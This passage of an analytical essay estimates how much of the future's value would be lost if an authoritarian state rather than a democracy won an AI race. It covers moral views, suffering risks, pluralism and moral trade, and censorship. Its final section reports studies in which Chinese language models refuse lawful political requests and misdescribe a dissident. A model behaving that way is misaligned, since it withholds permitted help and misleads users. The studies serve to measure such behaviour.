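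On a linear view, the same futures give an L of 25%. A linear view can also be demanding, if the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary good lives. On some utilitarian views, for instance, the best use might be to create minds capable of much greater happiness than any human. Suppose such uses produce a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as ordinary lives in the democratic future. If neither winner pursues them, both futures miss at least 99.9% of the possible value, and L is still 25%. If the democratic winner devotes 1% of its resources to them and the authoritarian winner 0.2%, both futures still miss almost all of the possible value, but L rises to 75%.

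None of these calculations gives any value to freedom itself. OscarD acknowledges that valuing democracy or human rights regardless of welfare makes the party's future look considerably worse. Suppose that free and legitimate government is half of what matters and welfare, on the bounded view, is the other half. If the democratic winner achieves 80% of the first half and the authoritarian winner 10%, L is 39%. If freedom instead multiplies the value of everything else, so that happiness under illegitimate rule is worth only a fraction of happiness under free government, L is 88%.

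All the inputs behind this table are illustrative. Values are shares of the best feasible future.

| View of value | V_D | V_A | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, welfare only | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Linear, neither winner pursues the best uses | 0.1% | 0.075% | 25% |
| Linear, 1% and 0.2% of resources go to the best uses | 1.1% | 0.27% | 75% |
| Bounded, freedom is half of what matters | 90% | 55% | 39% |
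| Bounded, freedom multiplies welfare | 80% | 10% | 88% |

Of the views considered here, only the bounded, welfare-only view implies that L is very small if lives are fairly good, as OscarD predicts. Common sense is supposed to be this view's main support, but the view doesn't fit common sense well, because the common-sense utopia is free as well as rich and lets people choose among many groups and cultures. An authoritarian regime could provide the same wealth without that freedom and choice. People who find the common-sense utopia nearly perfect might not find it so under a permanent ruler nobody chose.

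How generous a ruler would have to be also depends on whether value is bounded or linear in resources. Forethought considers an argument that even slightly altruistic people would do a great deal of good if they were rich enough. They would satisfy their selfish wants long before using up a galaxy's resources, and could spend nearly all the rest on doing good. Forethought is not convinced, because a ruler might want to live as long as possible, or to build endless temples to a favoured god, and such projects can use unlimited resources. But suppose a ruler with 10²² stars spends only a millionth of them, or 10¹⁶ stars, on other people's welfare. On a bounded view, that is far more than might be needed to come close to the maximum possible value, while on a linear view it achieves a millionth of what the ruler could have achieved.

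### Futures with a great deal of suffering

By the same arithmetic, a ruler who used a millionth of those stars to punish enemies could cause suffering across 10¹⁶ star systems. The average quality of ordinary life doesn't reflect this possibility, so it needs a separate estimate.

The historical record gives some reason to expect more deliberate cruelty if an authoritarian state wins. Althaus and colleagues classified deaths from mass violence since 1800 and attributed 60% to totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life, 30% to other authoritarian regimes, and less than 3% to democracies. These shares don't adjust for population, and democracies governed few people for much of that period. Althaus and colleagues also say that many of their classifications are debatable. They think a leader's ideology matters more than the form of government, and suggest in a footnote that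 today's largest authoritarian states are more pragmatic than the most fanatical movements of the past. Cruel leaders are another danger, particularly where nobody can remove them.

Suffering can also come from neglect. Factory farming exists in democracies and dictatorships alike, and either kind of government could mistreat digital minds because it did not believe they could feel. Even if both regimes neglected suffering equally, this could raise L, because the same gap between them would be a larger share of what a democratic winner would achieve. For example, if V_D would be 10% and V_A 8%, L is 20%. Subtracting four percentage points from each for suffering that both regimes ignore leaves 6% and 4%, which raises L to 33%.

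### How many people want a hell?

Deliberate suffering on a cosmic scale requires someone to want it. The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on OscarD's post, argued that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, which would count against a Western winner. Althaus replied by citing the survey mentioned at the end of the previous section, which suggested the opposite.

Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, and kept the 1,084 who passed data-quality checks. One statement in the survey read: "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and specified extreme suffering forever for all evil people. Two similar statements described a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and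 one of them was about whether respondents would create it themselves.

To count as consistent endorsers of a statement, respondents had to agree with it, choose "Forever" from a list of eleven durations when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. In his reply to Wei Dai, Althaus gave the share of consistent endorsers as about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States. The full write-up groups the countries and, for the statement about creating hell, reports 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

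OscarD found this troubling, and thought it well above the small share of people who will agree with almost anything in a poll. Wei Dai suspected that respondents had been careless, having first seen unfiltered figures for China that seemed too extreme to believe. After Althaus corrected the figures, Wei Dai argued that if Chinese respondents had been less careful to begin with, even the filtered Chinese sample might contain more noise. Harris answered that random clicking would rarely satisfy all the conditions, and that the share of consistent endorsers held up even with every attention check removed.

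A rough calculation supports her on random clicking. Agreement covered three points on a seven-point scale, "Forever" was one of eleven options, and nearly every slider position was at least 1%, so purely random answers would qualify about 4% of the time. But careless people do not always click at random. Someone who tends to agree with statements and pick the last option in a list would qualify much more often, because "Forever" came last. Before the consistency conditions were applied, 51–57% of the filtered respondents in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed that people should create hell, compared with 18–20% in the United States and Britain. The large drop in the first group after the conditions were applied suggests that many of those answers meant little.

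Another weakness of the comparison between countries is that the researchers recruited the American and British respondents through one online service, Prolific, and the rest through another, Positly. The choice of service can greatly change the sample. Among Americans, 39% of those recruited through Prolific were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of those recruited through Positly. The gap of a few points between China and the United States could therefore come from recruitment or translation. The finding that a noticeable minority in every country gives these answers is more secure, though Althaus and colleagues warn that people reading quickly may have meant only that they disapprove of evil.

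Few people who give such an answer would ordinarily act on it. But the researchers point out that with a sufficiently powerful AI, acting on a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey question.

The number of people whose wishes count probably affects L more than their nationality does. If one in eight people would create a hell, a democracy would not create one unless those people persuaded many others or gained control of the government, whereas a single ruler would not have to persuade anyone. If an authoritarian ruler were drawn at random from the Chinese respondents, the chance of getting a consistent endorser would be about one in six. For the chance of a deliberately created hell to be 5%, about three in ten of the endorsers who became rulers would have to go through with it. Real rulers are not drawn at random, and the struggle for power could favour people who are more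 vengeful than average or more calculating. The 5% is an assumption based on this reasoning, and the survey cannot confirm it.

### What a 5% chance does to L

Let p be the chance that an authoritarian victory leads to a strongly negative future, −N the value of that future, and v_A the average value of an authoritarian future otherwise. Then

V_A = (1 − p)v_A − pN

and the added risk raises L by p(v_A + N)/V_D. The table applies a 5% chance to two illustrative cases. In both, an authoritarian future is 10% less valuable than a democratic one if the worst does not happen. A value of −100% means a future as bad as the best feasible future is good.

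| Value of the strongly negative future | L if V_D is 80% | L if V_D is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No such risk | 10% | 10% |
| −10% | 15% | 20% |
| −100% | 21% | 65% |
| −1,000% | 77% | 515% |

Giving suffering more weight than happiness helps explain the last row. Someone who gives it ten times the weight, the top of MacAskill's range, would assign −1,000% to a future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness. For that person, a 5% risk of such a future outweighs all the assumptions in the table about ordinary lives. The effect could be even larger on a bounded view that caps the total of goods but not of bads.

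In the previous section's Monte Carlo simulation, about 5% of Chinese-led futures were also worse than extinction, but L was only 16%. The simulation's normal distribution makes most of those futures only mildly bad, with an average of about −0.2 on its scale. It gives almost no probability to a future devoted to punishment, so the 16% figure offers no reassurance about the worst case.

A democratic winner could also produce such a future, for example if a cruel leader later seized power or voters wanted enemies punished. In the case where V_D is 10% and a negative future is worth −100%, giving the democratic winner a 2% chance of that future lowers L from 65% to about 54%. If its chance were also 5%, L would be about 21%.

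## Does spreading power among many groups raise the value of the future?

A ruler can punish enemies or do good without anyone's agreement. *Pluralism*, or lasting power held by many groups with different values, restrains both, so it does not automatically make the future better. In the simplest case, it makes no difference to expected value.

### A hundred groups

Suppose a hundred groups hold equal resources and don't trade with each other. Only one aims at what the correct moral view recommends, and the other 99 produce nothing of value by that standard. Readers who doubt that there is a correct view can substitute the values they would hold after careful thought.

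On a linear view, pluralism then gives the good groups 1% of all resources, and the future achieves 1% of its possible value. If a single randomly chosen group rules instead, the future has a 1% chance of achieving all of its possible value and a 99% chance of achieving none. The expected value is 1% of the possible value either way, so L is 0 and only the spread of outcomes differs.

On a linear view, dividing the world equally among groups has the same expected value as giving all of it to one group chosen at random. Both are worth the average of what each group would achieve with everything. This holds for any number of groups, whether they are useful, useless or cruel. If one group in a hundred would fill its territory with torture, pluralism guarantees torture in 1% of the reachable universe, while a randomly chosen ruler brings a 1% chance of torture everywhere. Anyone who thinks pluralism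 is better in expectation has to explain which assumption fails.

### Diminishing returns

One candidate is linearity. If value grows with the square root of the share of resources devoted to the good, pluralism's 1% share produces a value of 0.1. The random ruler has a 1% chance of producing a value of 1, for an expected value of 0.01, so L is 90%. Even if value grows with the share raised to the power of 0.9, which is close to linear, L is 37%.

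Increasing returns would reverse the result. If the best projects needed most of the available resources, so that value grew with the square of the share of resources they received, pluralism would produce a value of only 0.0001, while the random ruler would still be worth 0.01.

The 90% also depends on assuming that the other 99 groups produce nothing. The next table, whose inputs are all illustrative, keeps the square root but lets those groups do some good without aiming at it.

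| Good done by each of the other groups, per unit of resources, compared with the good-seeking group | Value under pluralism | Expected value under a random ruler | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 1% as much | 0.14 | 0.11 | 23% |
| 25% as much | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.5% |

In the last row, nearly any ruler would achieve about half of the possible value, so sharing power adds almost nothing. Diminishing returns therefore strongly favour pluralism only if most groups would do very little good with their resources. People who hold a bounded view and expect decent lives under almost any government can't use this argument to support a large L.

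### Who reaches the top

Assuming that a sole ruler is a randomly chosen person probably makes sole rule look better than it is. People who suspect that their own values are mistaken, or who think that power requires consent, have more reason not to seize it than ruthless people do. If this selection effect cuts the chance that a sole ruler aims at the good from one in 100 to one in 500, V_A falls to 0.2% while V_D stays at 1%, so L is 80% even on a linear view without trade.

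The one in 500 figure is invented, and the direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Idealists may fight harder for power than people who only want to be comfortable, and some of them may have the right ideals. Democracies also select for ambition, although winning does not give a democratic leader control of everything.

An authoritarian state may be ruled by a party elite rather than one person. Suppose 25 people share control equally and each has an independent 1% chance of aiming at the good. The expected share of resources going to the good is still 1%, so nothing changes if value is linear in that share. If value is the square root of the share actually going to the good, the expected value is about 0.047, compared with 0.01 for a single ruler and 0.1 for the hundred groups, and L falls from 90% to about 53%.

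However, the members of a ruling elite probably don't hold independent views. A party promotes people who agree with its leaders, and 25 people who share one ideology are hardly more diverse than one person. An elite also loses its diversity if one member purges the rest. Estimating L for a particular party-state requires knowing how much its senior figures really disagree, and whether those who lose an argument would keep any power after the state won.

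### How trade could turn 1% into much more

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) works out the idea of a moral trade, in which groups with different values each give up what they care about less for what they care about more. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the trade makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

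Trade can benefit even people with opposing goals. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both people would do better by their own standards if they sent the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

The gains could be far larger if groups were dividing up galaxies. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want an ordinary utopia and a small minority are utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get almost everything they want, even if the minority began with a very small share.

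In the hundred-group example, suppose that 90 groups would be content with part of the Milky Way and ten, including the one that aims at the good, want as many resources as they can get. The 90 trade their claims on distant galaxies for nearby resources, and the ten divide those galaxies among themselves. The good-seeking group ends up with about 10% of everything instead of 1%. A random ruler is still worth 1% in expectation, so L is 90% on a linear view. An easily satisfied dictator might leave the distant galaxies unused or give them away, but nobody else would have anything to trade for them.

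The tenfold increase is in line with a rough guess by Moorhouse and MacAskill. They suggest that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about ten in N of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. But altruists disagree with one another, so the group with the correct view would probably get less than the altruists' total share.

### When the bargains would work

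Trade helps only if the groups want different things. Some might care about habitable planets and others about raw materials, or some might want resources soon while others are willing to wait. They might also differ in how much risk they will accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise.

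Mutual gains shrink when both sides want to use every galaxy in their own specific way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such gains are especially unlikely if the dominant views are linear and do not discount the future. Superficially similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

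Wealth could make this problem worse, since very rich people might spend their surplus on projects like the endless temples of the previous section. MacAskill estimates that billionaires now give away only around 6% of their investment income, which is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people generous. If wealth led many more groups to want galaxies for their own projects, the good-seeking group would have more competitors and its share would drop below 10%. If all hundred groups wanted every galaxy they could get and placed no value on each other's projects, its share would fall back to 1%.

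The timing of a bargain therefore matters. People who are still poor by cosmic standards might sell a claim on distant galaxies for goods that would greatly improve their lives. Once they have those goods, they could demand a much higher price for the claim.

The parties also need to trust each other. Ord separates factual trust, the belief that the other side is keeping the deal, from counterfactual trust, the belief that it would not have acted the same way without the deal. Victoria could ask Paul what he has been eating, but neither of them can be certain that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible and negotiation very easy, which would largely solve the factual problem. The counterfactual problem is harder, and people might even take up a practice, such as eating meat, in the hope of being paid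 to stop.

Finally, a trade is guaranteed to look good only to the people who make it. Ord points out that it can make the world worse in the eyes of others, and perhaps according to the correct moral view, though he thinks neither would usually happen. Animals and digital minds with no resources cannot bargain for themselves, but they could benefit if a minority cared about them. For example, a small group could pay for digital minds to be treated well across a whole civilisation if this cost their owners little.

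### Why concentrated power would block this route

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are most likely to reach a mostly-great future, one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future, through partial agreement and trade. They start from the premise that few possible futures are this good and that people are unlikely to reach one by accident, then compare three ways of reaching one.

The first is for nearly everyone with power to discover the correct moral view and act on it. If that happened reliably, "even a global dictatorship" would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because the dictator would be converted too. A surprising number of people who read drafts believed this. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not, partly because people who learned what morality required might not want to do it. Separately, pluralism may also help moral views develop by letting people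 test more ideas.

The future might also turn out mostly great even if nobody aims at the good, just as self-interested trade has made humanity rich without anyone intending it. They think this is unlikely too. Self-interest gives people reasons to improve their own lives but little reason to create other good lives, and it might even lead them to create miserable digital servants.

Partial agreement requires much less, only that some minority, which could be as small as one person in a million, reaches the correct view and wants to devote most of its resources to it. That minority can then trade with everyone else to bring about what the correct view recommends. Pluralism matters because a small ruling group probably would not include anyone from that minority. If one person in a million holds the correct view, a world of eight billion people contains about 8,000 of them, but the chance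 that a randomly chosen ruling group of 20 includes at least one is about one in 50,000.

MacAskill's changing estimates give some idea of how much this argument could matter. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10%. If the whole rise from 1% came from trade, and an authoritarian winner made trade impossible, L would be 80–90%. He does not draw this conclusion, and it is probably too strong. Part of the rise reflects hope for moral agreement, which could also benefit a dictator, and a divided party elite could trade among its own members.

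The argument favours democracy only while power stays divided, and it is uncertain whether a democratic winner would keep it divided. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists' share of resources might grow, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save and perhaps to have children. But the decisions that settle the future could be made long before that share has grown much. Any other patient group's share would also grow in this way, even if the group only wanted to build monuments to itself.

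### Threats

People who care about different things can also hurt each other with less harm to themselves. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, animals suffer even though nobody wanted that for its own sake. If he gives in, he loses resources that he would have used well. Either way, Bob considers the outcome worse than if Alice had never existed.

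Even a few such threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose, for illustration, that trade raises the good-seeking group's share to 10% of all resources, as before, but other groups spend a small share of all resources on carrying out threats. Suppose also that each unit spent on threats produces as much suffering as a unit spent on the good produces happiness. The table shows the value of this plural future when suffering has the same weight as happiness, and when it has four or ten times the weight, the two ends of MacAskill's range.

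| Resources spent on carrying out threats | Equal weight | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.9% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 1% |
| 2% | 8% | 2% | −10% |
| 3% | 7% | −2% | −20% |

A random ruler with no rivals has nobody to extort, so the expected value of sole rule stays at 1%. If suffering has ten times the weight of happiness, pluralism loses its advantage when groups use 0.9% of all resources on threats, and sole rule is better if they use more. If suffering and happiness have equal weight, groups would have to use 9% to cancel that advantage.

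Successful extortion also lowers the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own without anyone carrying out a threat. If the good-seeking group gave up half of its 10%, V_D would be 5% and L would be 80% instead of 90%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources. Under that assumption, they expect a mostly-great future to be likely on only one of the main kinds of moral view, in which value has an upper limit, goods and bads are combined in a single total, and bads do not weigh much more than goods. If society could prevent threats, they think trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of bounded view they consider, and linear views would be the main remaining problem.

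Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats closely. Little has been written publicly about them, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A single winning state has one advantage over a world of rival powers: it can outlaw extortion and has the force to punish it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Factions within an authoritarian winner's elite could also threaten each other.

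### What a majority may forbid

Dividing resources among a hundred groups differs from letting them vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could vote to ban activities that it doesn't value but a minority values very highly. In the trade example, such a ban would make the good-seeking group's 10% worth nothing, and a 90% chance of one would reduce V_D to 1% and L to 0.

Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* contrasts pluralist democracy with a "homogenizing" kind that would organise all of society around the majority's supposed values. In the United States, the Christian majority can elect Christian leaders but can't make everyone else go to church. A democratic winner that limited its majority's power in this way would resemble the hundred groups much more closely than one that didn't.

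Some bans would be valuable, however. In the survey discussed in the previous section, more than one in ten American respondents consistently endorsed creating a hell for evil people. If every group could do as it liked with its own galaxies, some might build such a hell, and trade would prevent this only if others could offer them enough to give it up. The best arrangement would forbid cruelty and allow strange but harmless projects. It would have to stop a majority from banning harmless projects as cruel, which is difficult when people disagree about which beings can suffer.

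### The "deep democracy" debate

So far the comparison has been made from an impartial point of view. Someone who wants the future to go well by particular standards faces a more awkward choice, because control by people who share them would seem better than any compromise.

In the EA Forum post *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues for shared control through deep democracy, which means aligning advanced AI to a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. Present electoral systems fall far short of this. John presents deep democracy as the next-best option for people who cannot impose their own values on the future or think it would be wrong to try.

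John also makes a self-interested case. Suppose the best use of matter, by your standards, is 10²⁰ times as valuable as what others would do with it. If a majority that has never heard of this use decides everything, you get almost none of the possible value. You would get vastly more, about a thousandth of it, by controlling a thousandth of the resources. This is a good argument against majority rule, but it doesn't show that you should prefer a guaranteed thousandth of the resources to a gamble on controlling all of them. If value is linear in resources, a one in a thousand chance of sole control is worth the same, as in the hundred-group calculation.

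One commenter argued that, if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed, individuals best promote what they care about by having their AI promote it, so deep democracy would not be a stable choice. The commenter added that a leader with total power who was open to being wrong, willing to deliberate and concerned for others might do no worse in expectation by acting on their own views than by handing over power. Another commenter thought an AI aligned to the commenter's own values would probably treat everyone well, and would treat animals and digital minds better than one aligned to the public's values.

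The reply was that most people do better under a compromise than under a fight for control. Suppose each of the hundred groups can expect 10% of what it wants through sharing and trade. A group does better by fighting for sole control only if its chance of winning is above 10%, or above 20% if the fighting would destroy half of everything. Only one group can win, so their chances average 1%, and at most nine could have a chance above 10%. John conceded that someone who already has a lot of power might rationally gamble on dictatorship, but thought that wasteful races and the risk of punishment by others counted against it.

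Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason not to seek power for oneself. If people's values never converge, someone with a billionth of all power who multiplied it by a hundred over a lifetime might raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by a millionth of what full control would achieve. If values do tend to converge under good conditions, and a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% as much as full control would achieve, the same person could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. They think this is more achievable, and that people should act mainly on the assumption that values converge.

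Both arguments are weaker for a state close to winning an AI race. Its chance of success might be 50%, well above the 10% in the example, and its leaders already have far more than a billionth of all power. To them, racing for sole control could look better than sharing it. Ordinary citizens cannot reason in the same way, because their country's victory would not put people with their values in charge.

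Commenters also questioned whether bargaining would produce the promised gains. John favours Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains over a default outcome. Whoever sets the default can therefore decide the result, as one commenter's example shows. If the default is the world's current path, option A gives two parties gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so they choose B. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, option A's gains become 10,002 and 12, and option B's become 10,004 and 8. The products are now about 120,000 and 80,000, so they choose A.

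The same commenter had helped build a model in which different moral views bargained over a charitable budget. When each view could by default spend its own share as it wished, good compromises were impossible to find, because each view usually had projects that suited it very well. This is a small piece of evidence from a much simpler setting, but it supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about groups with specific, unlimited wants. If groups dividing up galaxies also failed to find good compromises, pluralism would be worth little more than the original 1%.

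Because L is measured from an individual's point of view, two people can also reach values of L with opposite signs without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose a democratic winner would let each of them achieve 10% of what they value. One shares the ruling party's ideology and thinks a victorious party would have a 30% chance of fully achieving it and would otherwise achieve none of it. By that person's standards, L is −200%, and an authoritarian victory would be a large gain. The other holds liberal values and gives the party only a 1% chance of achieving them, so L is 90%.

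## Would moral views keep improving under each regime?

The hundred-group example assumed that one group already wanted the right things and lacked only resources, but perhaps nobody wants the right things yet. If Europeans in 1700 had tried to design a perfect society, most would have kept women out of government, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes without noticing. MacAskill thinks people should act as if they have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". If he is right, the value of the future depends partly on whether people keep finding better moral ideas and acting on them after somebody wins the AI race.

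### The argument from moral progress

The case against an authoritarian winner is that the best futures probably need moral ideas that few or no people hold yet. In the past, such ideas often came out of open argument, and they spread when the people they concerned, such as slaves, workers and women, demanded better treatment. Authoritarian governments restrict both arguing and organising, so a permanent one would tend to keep its society's moral views close to what they were when it won.

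OscarD, whose EA Forum post predicted fairly high welfare under a victorious Chinese Communist Party, thinks such a future would lose most of its value because moral views would improve less. Over recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China and other authoritarian states later, if at all. OscarD argues that if there is a moral truth, it will probably seem strange to people of every current ideology, and a society that takes new ideas seriously has a better chance of finding it. Even people who don't believe in moral truth, OscarD adds, can expect a more open process to produce results that most of them would prefer.

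OscarD uses Taiwan as evidence that government matters more here than culture. Taiwan shares the mainland's heritage but does far better on liberalism, pluralism, and moral and institutional innovation. It had martial law until 1987 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, so its culture did not prevent rapid change once people could argue and organise. But Taiwan is only one case, and it is richer than the mainland and has relied on American support for decades, either of which could also have changed its values.

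In a podcast interview, MacAskill said that concentrated power would hinder moral progress. People improve their moral views partly by arguing with each other and having to defend their views in public, and a sole ruler doesn't have to do this. A dictator who wants to deny a minority its rights doesn't need to win over voters, as a democratic politician would, and may never hear the other side.

Even a small difference in how well two societies learn could produce a large L if the best futures need several separate insights. Suppose, for illustration, that a democratic winner has an 80% chance of finding and adopting each insight, an authoritarian winner has a 70% chance, and a future that misses any of them is worth nothing.

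| Insights needed | Democracy adopts them all | Authoritarian state adopts them all | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% | 74% |

The larger figures depend on the assumption that a society's chance of grasping each insight is independent of whether it grasps the others. If a society that grasps one insight always grasps the rest, L stays at 12.5% however many insights there are. The larger figures also depend on familiar moral ideas being far from sufficient. If a society could reach 90% of the value of the best feasible future with those ideas alone, L would be below 2% in every row.

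### Schools and censorship

The argument assumes that a government can hold back its people's views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies a Chinese reform that gave high schools new politics textbooks, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces adopted the books in different years between 2004 and 2010, and students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have used different books. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared how attitudes changed between year groups in provinces where the books had changed with how they changed in provinces where the books had not.

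Students who used the new books trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets, as the government intended. These shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation. The median persuasion rate was 8%, meaning that on a typical question the books persuaded about one in twelve of the students who would not otherwise have held the intended view.

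The government also hoped to make students care more about the environment, but their attitudes moved slightly the other way, by an amount that could be chance. It had no clear effect on their national or ethnic identity either. So a ruler who sincerely wanted to teach a better morality might also fail. The sample was unusual, since Peking University's students learn their textbooks better than most people but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. Only 18.6% of the students who received the survey answered it, although a follow-up on paper with a 78% response rate gave broadly similar results.

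Even one in twelve could matter, because a new moral idea starts with few supporters and can die out if it recruits slightly too slowly. For example, a movement of 1,000 people that grows by 10% a decade would have about 17,000 members after 300 years. If state teaching turned that growth into a 10% decline, about 40 would be left. The same pressure would kill bad ideas as easily as good ones, so the argument also depends on open debate favouring the good ones.

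Censorship can work even when it is easy to evade. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the state's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those who received the tools never used them. Fewer than 5% of the students without further incentives used them to read foreign news, according to a later Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

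Other students also received four months of newsletters and paid quizzes about foreign news. They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They came to trust the Chinese government less, expected slower economic growth, and were more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang ranked all the students by their knowledge and attitudes, and found that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

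What the students learned did not spread far. If one student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but might not if all of them also received the same encouragement.

This weakens the hope that moral debate would revive by itself if a secure regime stopped policing speech. After decades of censorship, people may not look for arguments they have never heard. The effect seems reversible, since a few months of prompting changed this, but the prompting came from academics and the news came from abroad. If one authoritarian state controlled the world, there would be no foreign press.

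Both studies measured political opinions, which are an imperfect guide to moral views. A student can stop trusting the government's growth figures without becoming more concerned about animals or future generations.

### Four decades of changing values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. *World Value Drift*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, summarises an analysis of 40 of the survey's questions, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. National values diverged over that period, most of all on questions such as whether homosexuality, divorce and abortion can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. The gap grew mainly because Western countries became more tolerant while average views in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

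That fits OscarD's impression that the West has led recent moral change, but it does not show that democracy was the reason. A country's income predicted how unusual its values were, but its political rights did not, even when the researchers left income out of the calculation. Neighbouring countries also grew more alike. The values of South Korea, a democracy, and Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, are closer than those of New Zealand and the Netherlands.

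Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per person in 2000, and both roughly doubled them over the next two decades. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30, although both ratings rose by about half. These numbers are consistent with Hong Kong's views following a different course from Canada's, but they could also be following the same course with a delay. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey, covering 2024 to 2026, may help to show which explanation is right.

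The survey can only track opinion on questions somebody has already thought to ask. The argument depends most on moral ideas nobody has had yet, and no survey can measure how close a society is to having them.

### What AI models will and won't discuss

People may soon do much of their moral thinking with AI, so the values of Chinese and American models could affect what each society learns. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from each country with thousands of people in both countries, using their answers to two questionnaires. One covers moral concerns such as loyalty, equality and purity, and the other asks whether 19 acts, including divorce and euthanasia, can ever be justified.

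Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference. On the 19 acts, Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, by about a tenth of the overall lean. On the questionnaire about moral concerns, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. So some of the models' lean may come from the way the comparison works, although it was much stronger than the lean in the Chinese participants' averages.

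Chinese and non-Chinese models differ sharply in how they answer questions about Chinese politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five non-Chinese models between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology does not explain all of it. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

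Overall refusal rates can hide this pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports refusal rates of 1.2% for GPT-5, about 2.6% for DeepSeek and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 across a wide range of social issues. But DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China, liberalism in China and the persecution of intellectuals. A society would need to discuss these subjects to reconsider how it is governed.

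Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. Chinese models refused far more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or invented place. They also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the organising was in support of the government. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American models in how much more often they refused political requests than other harmful ones.

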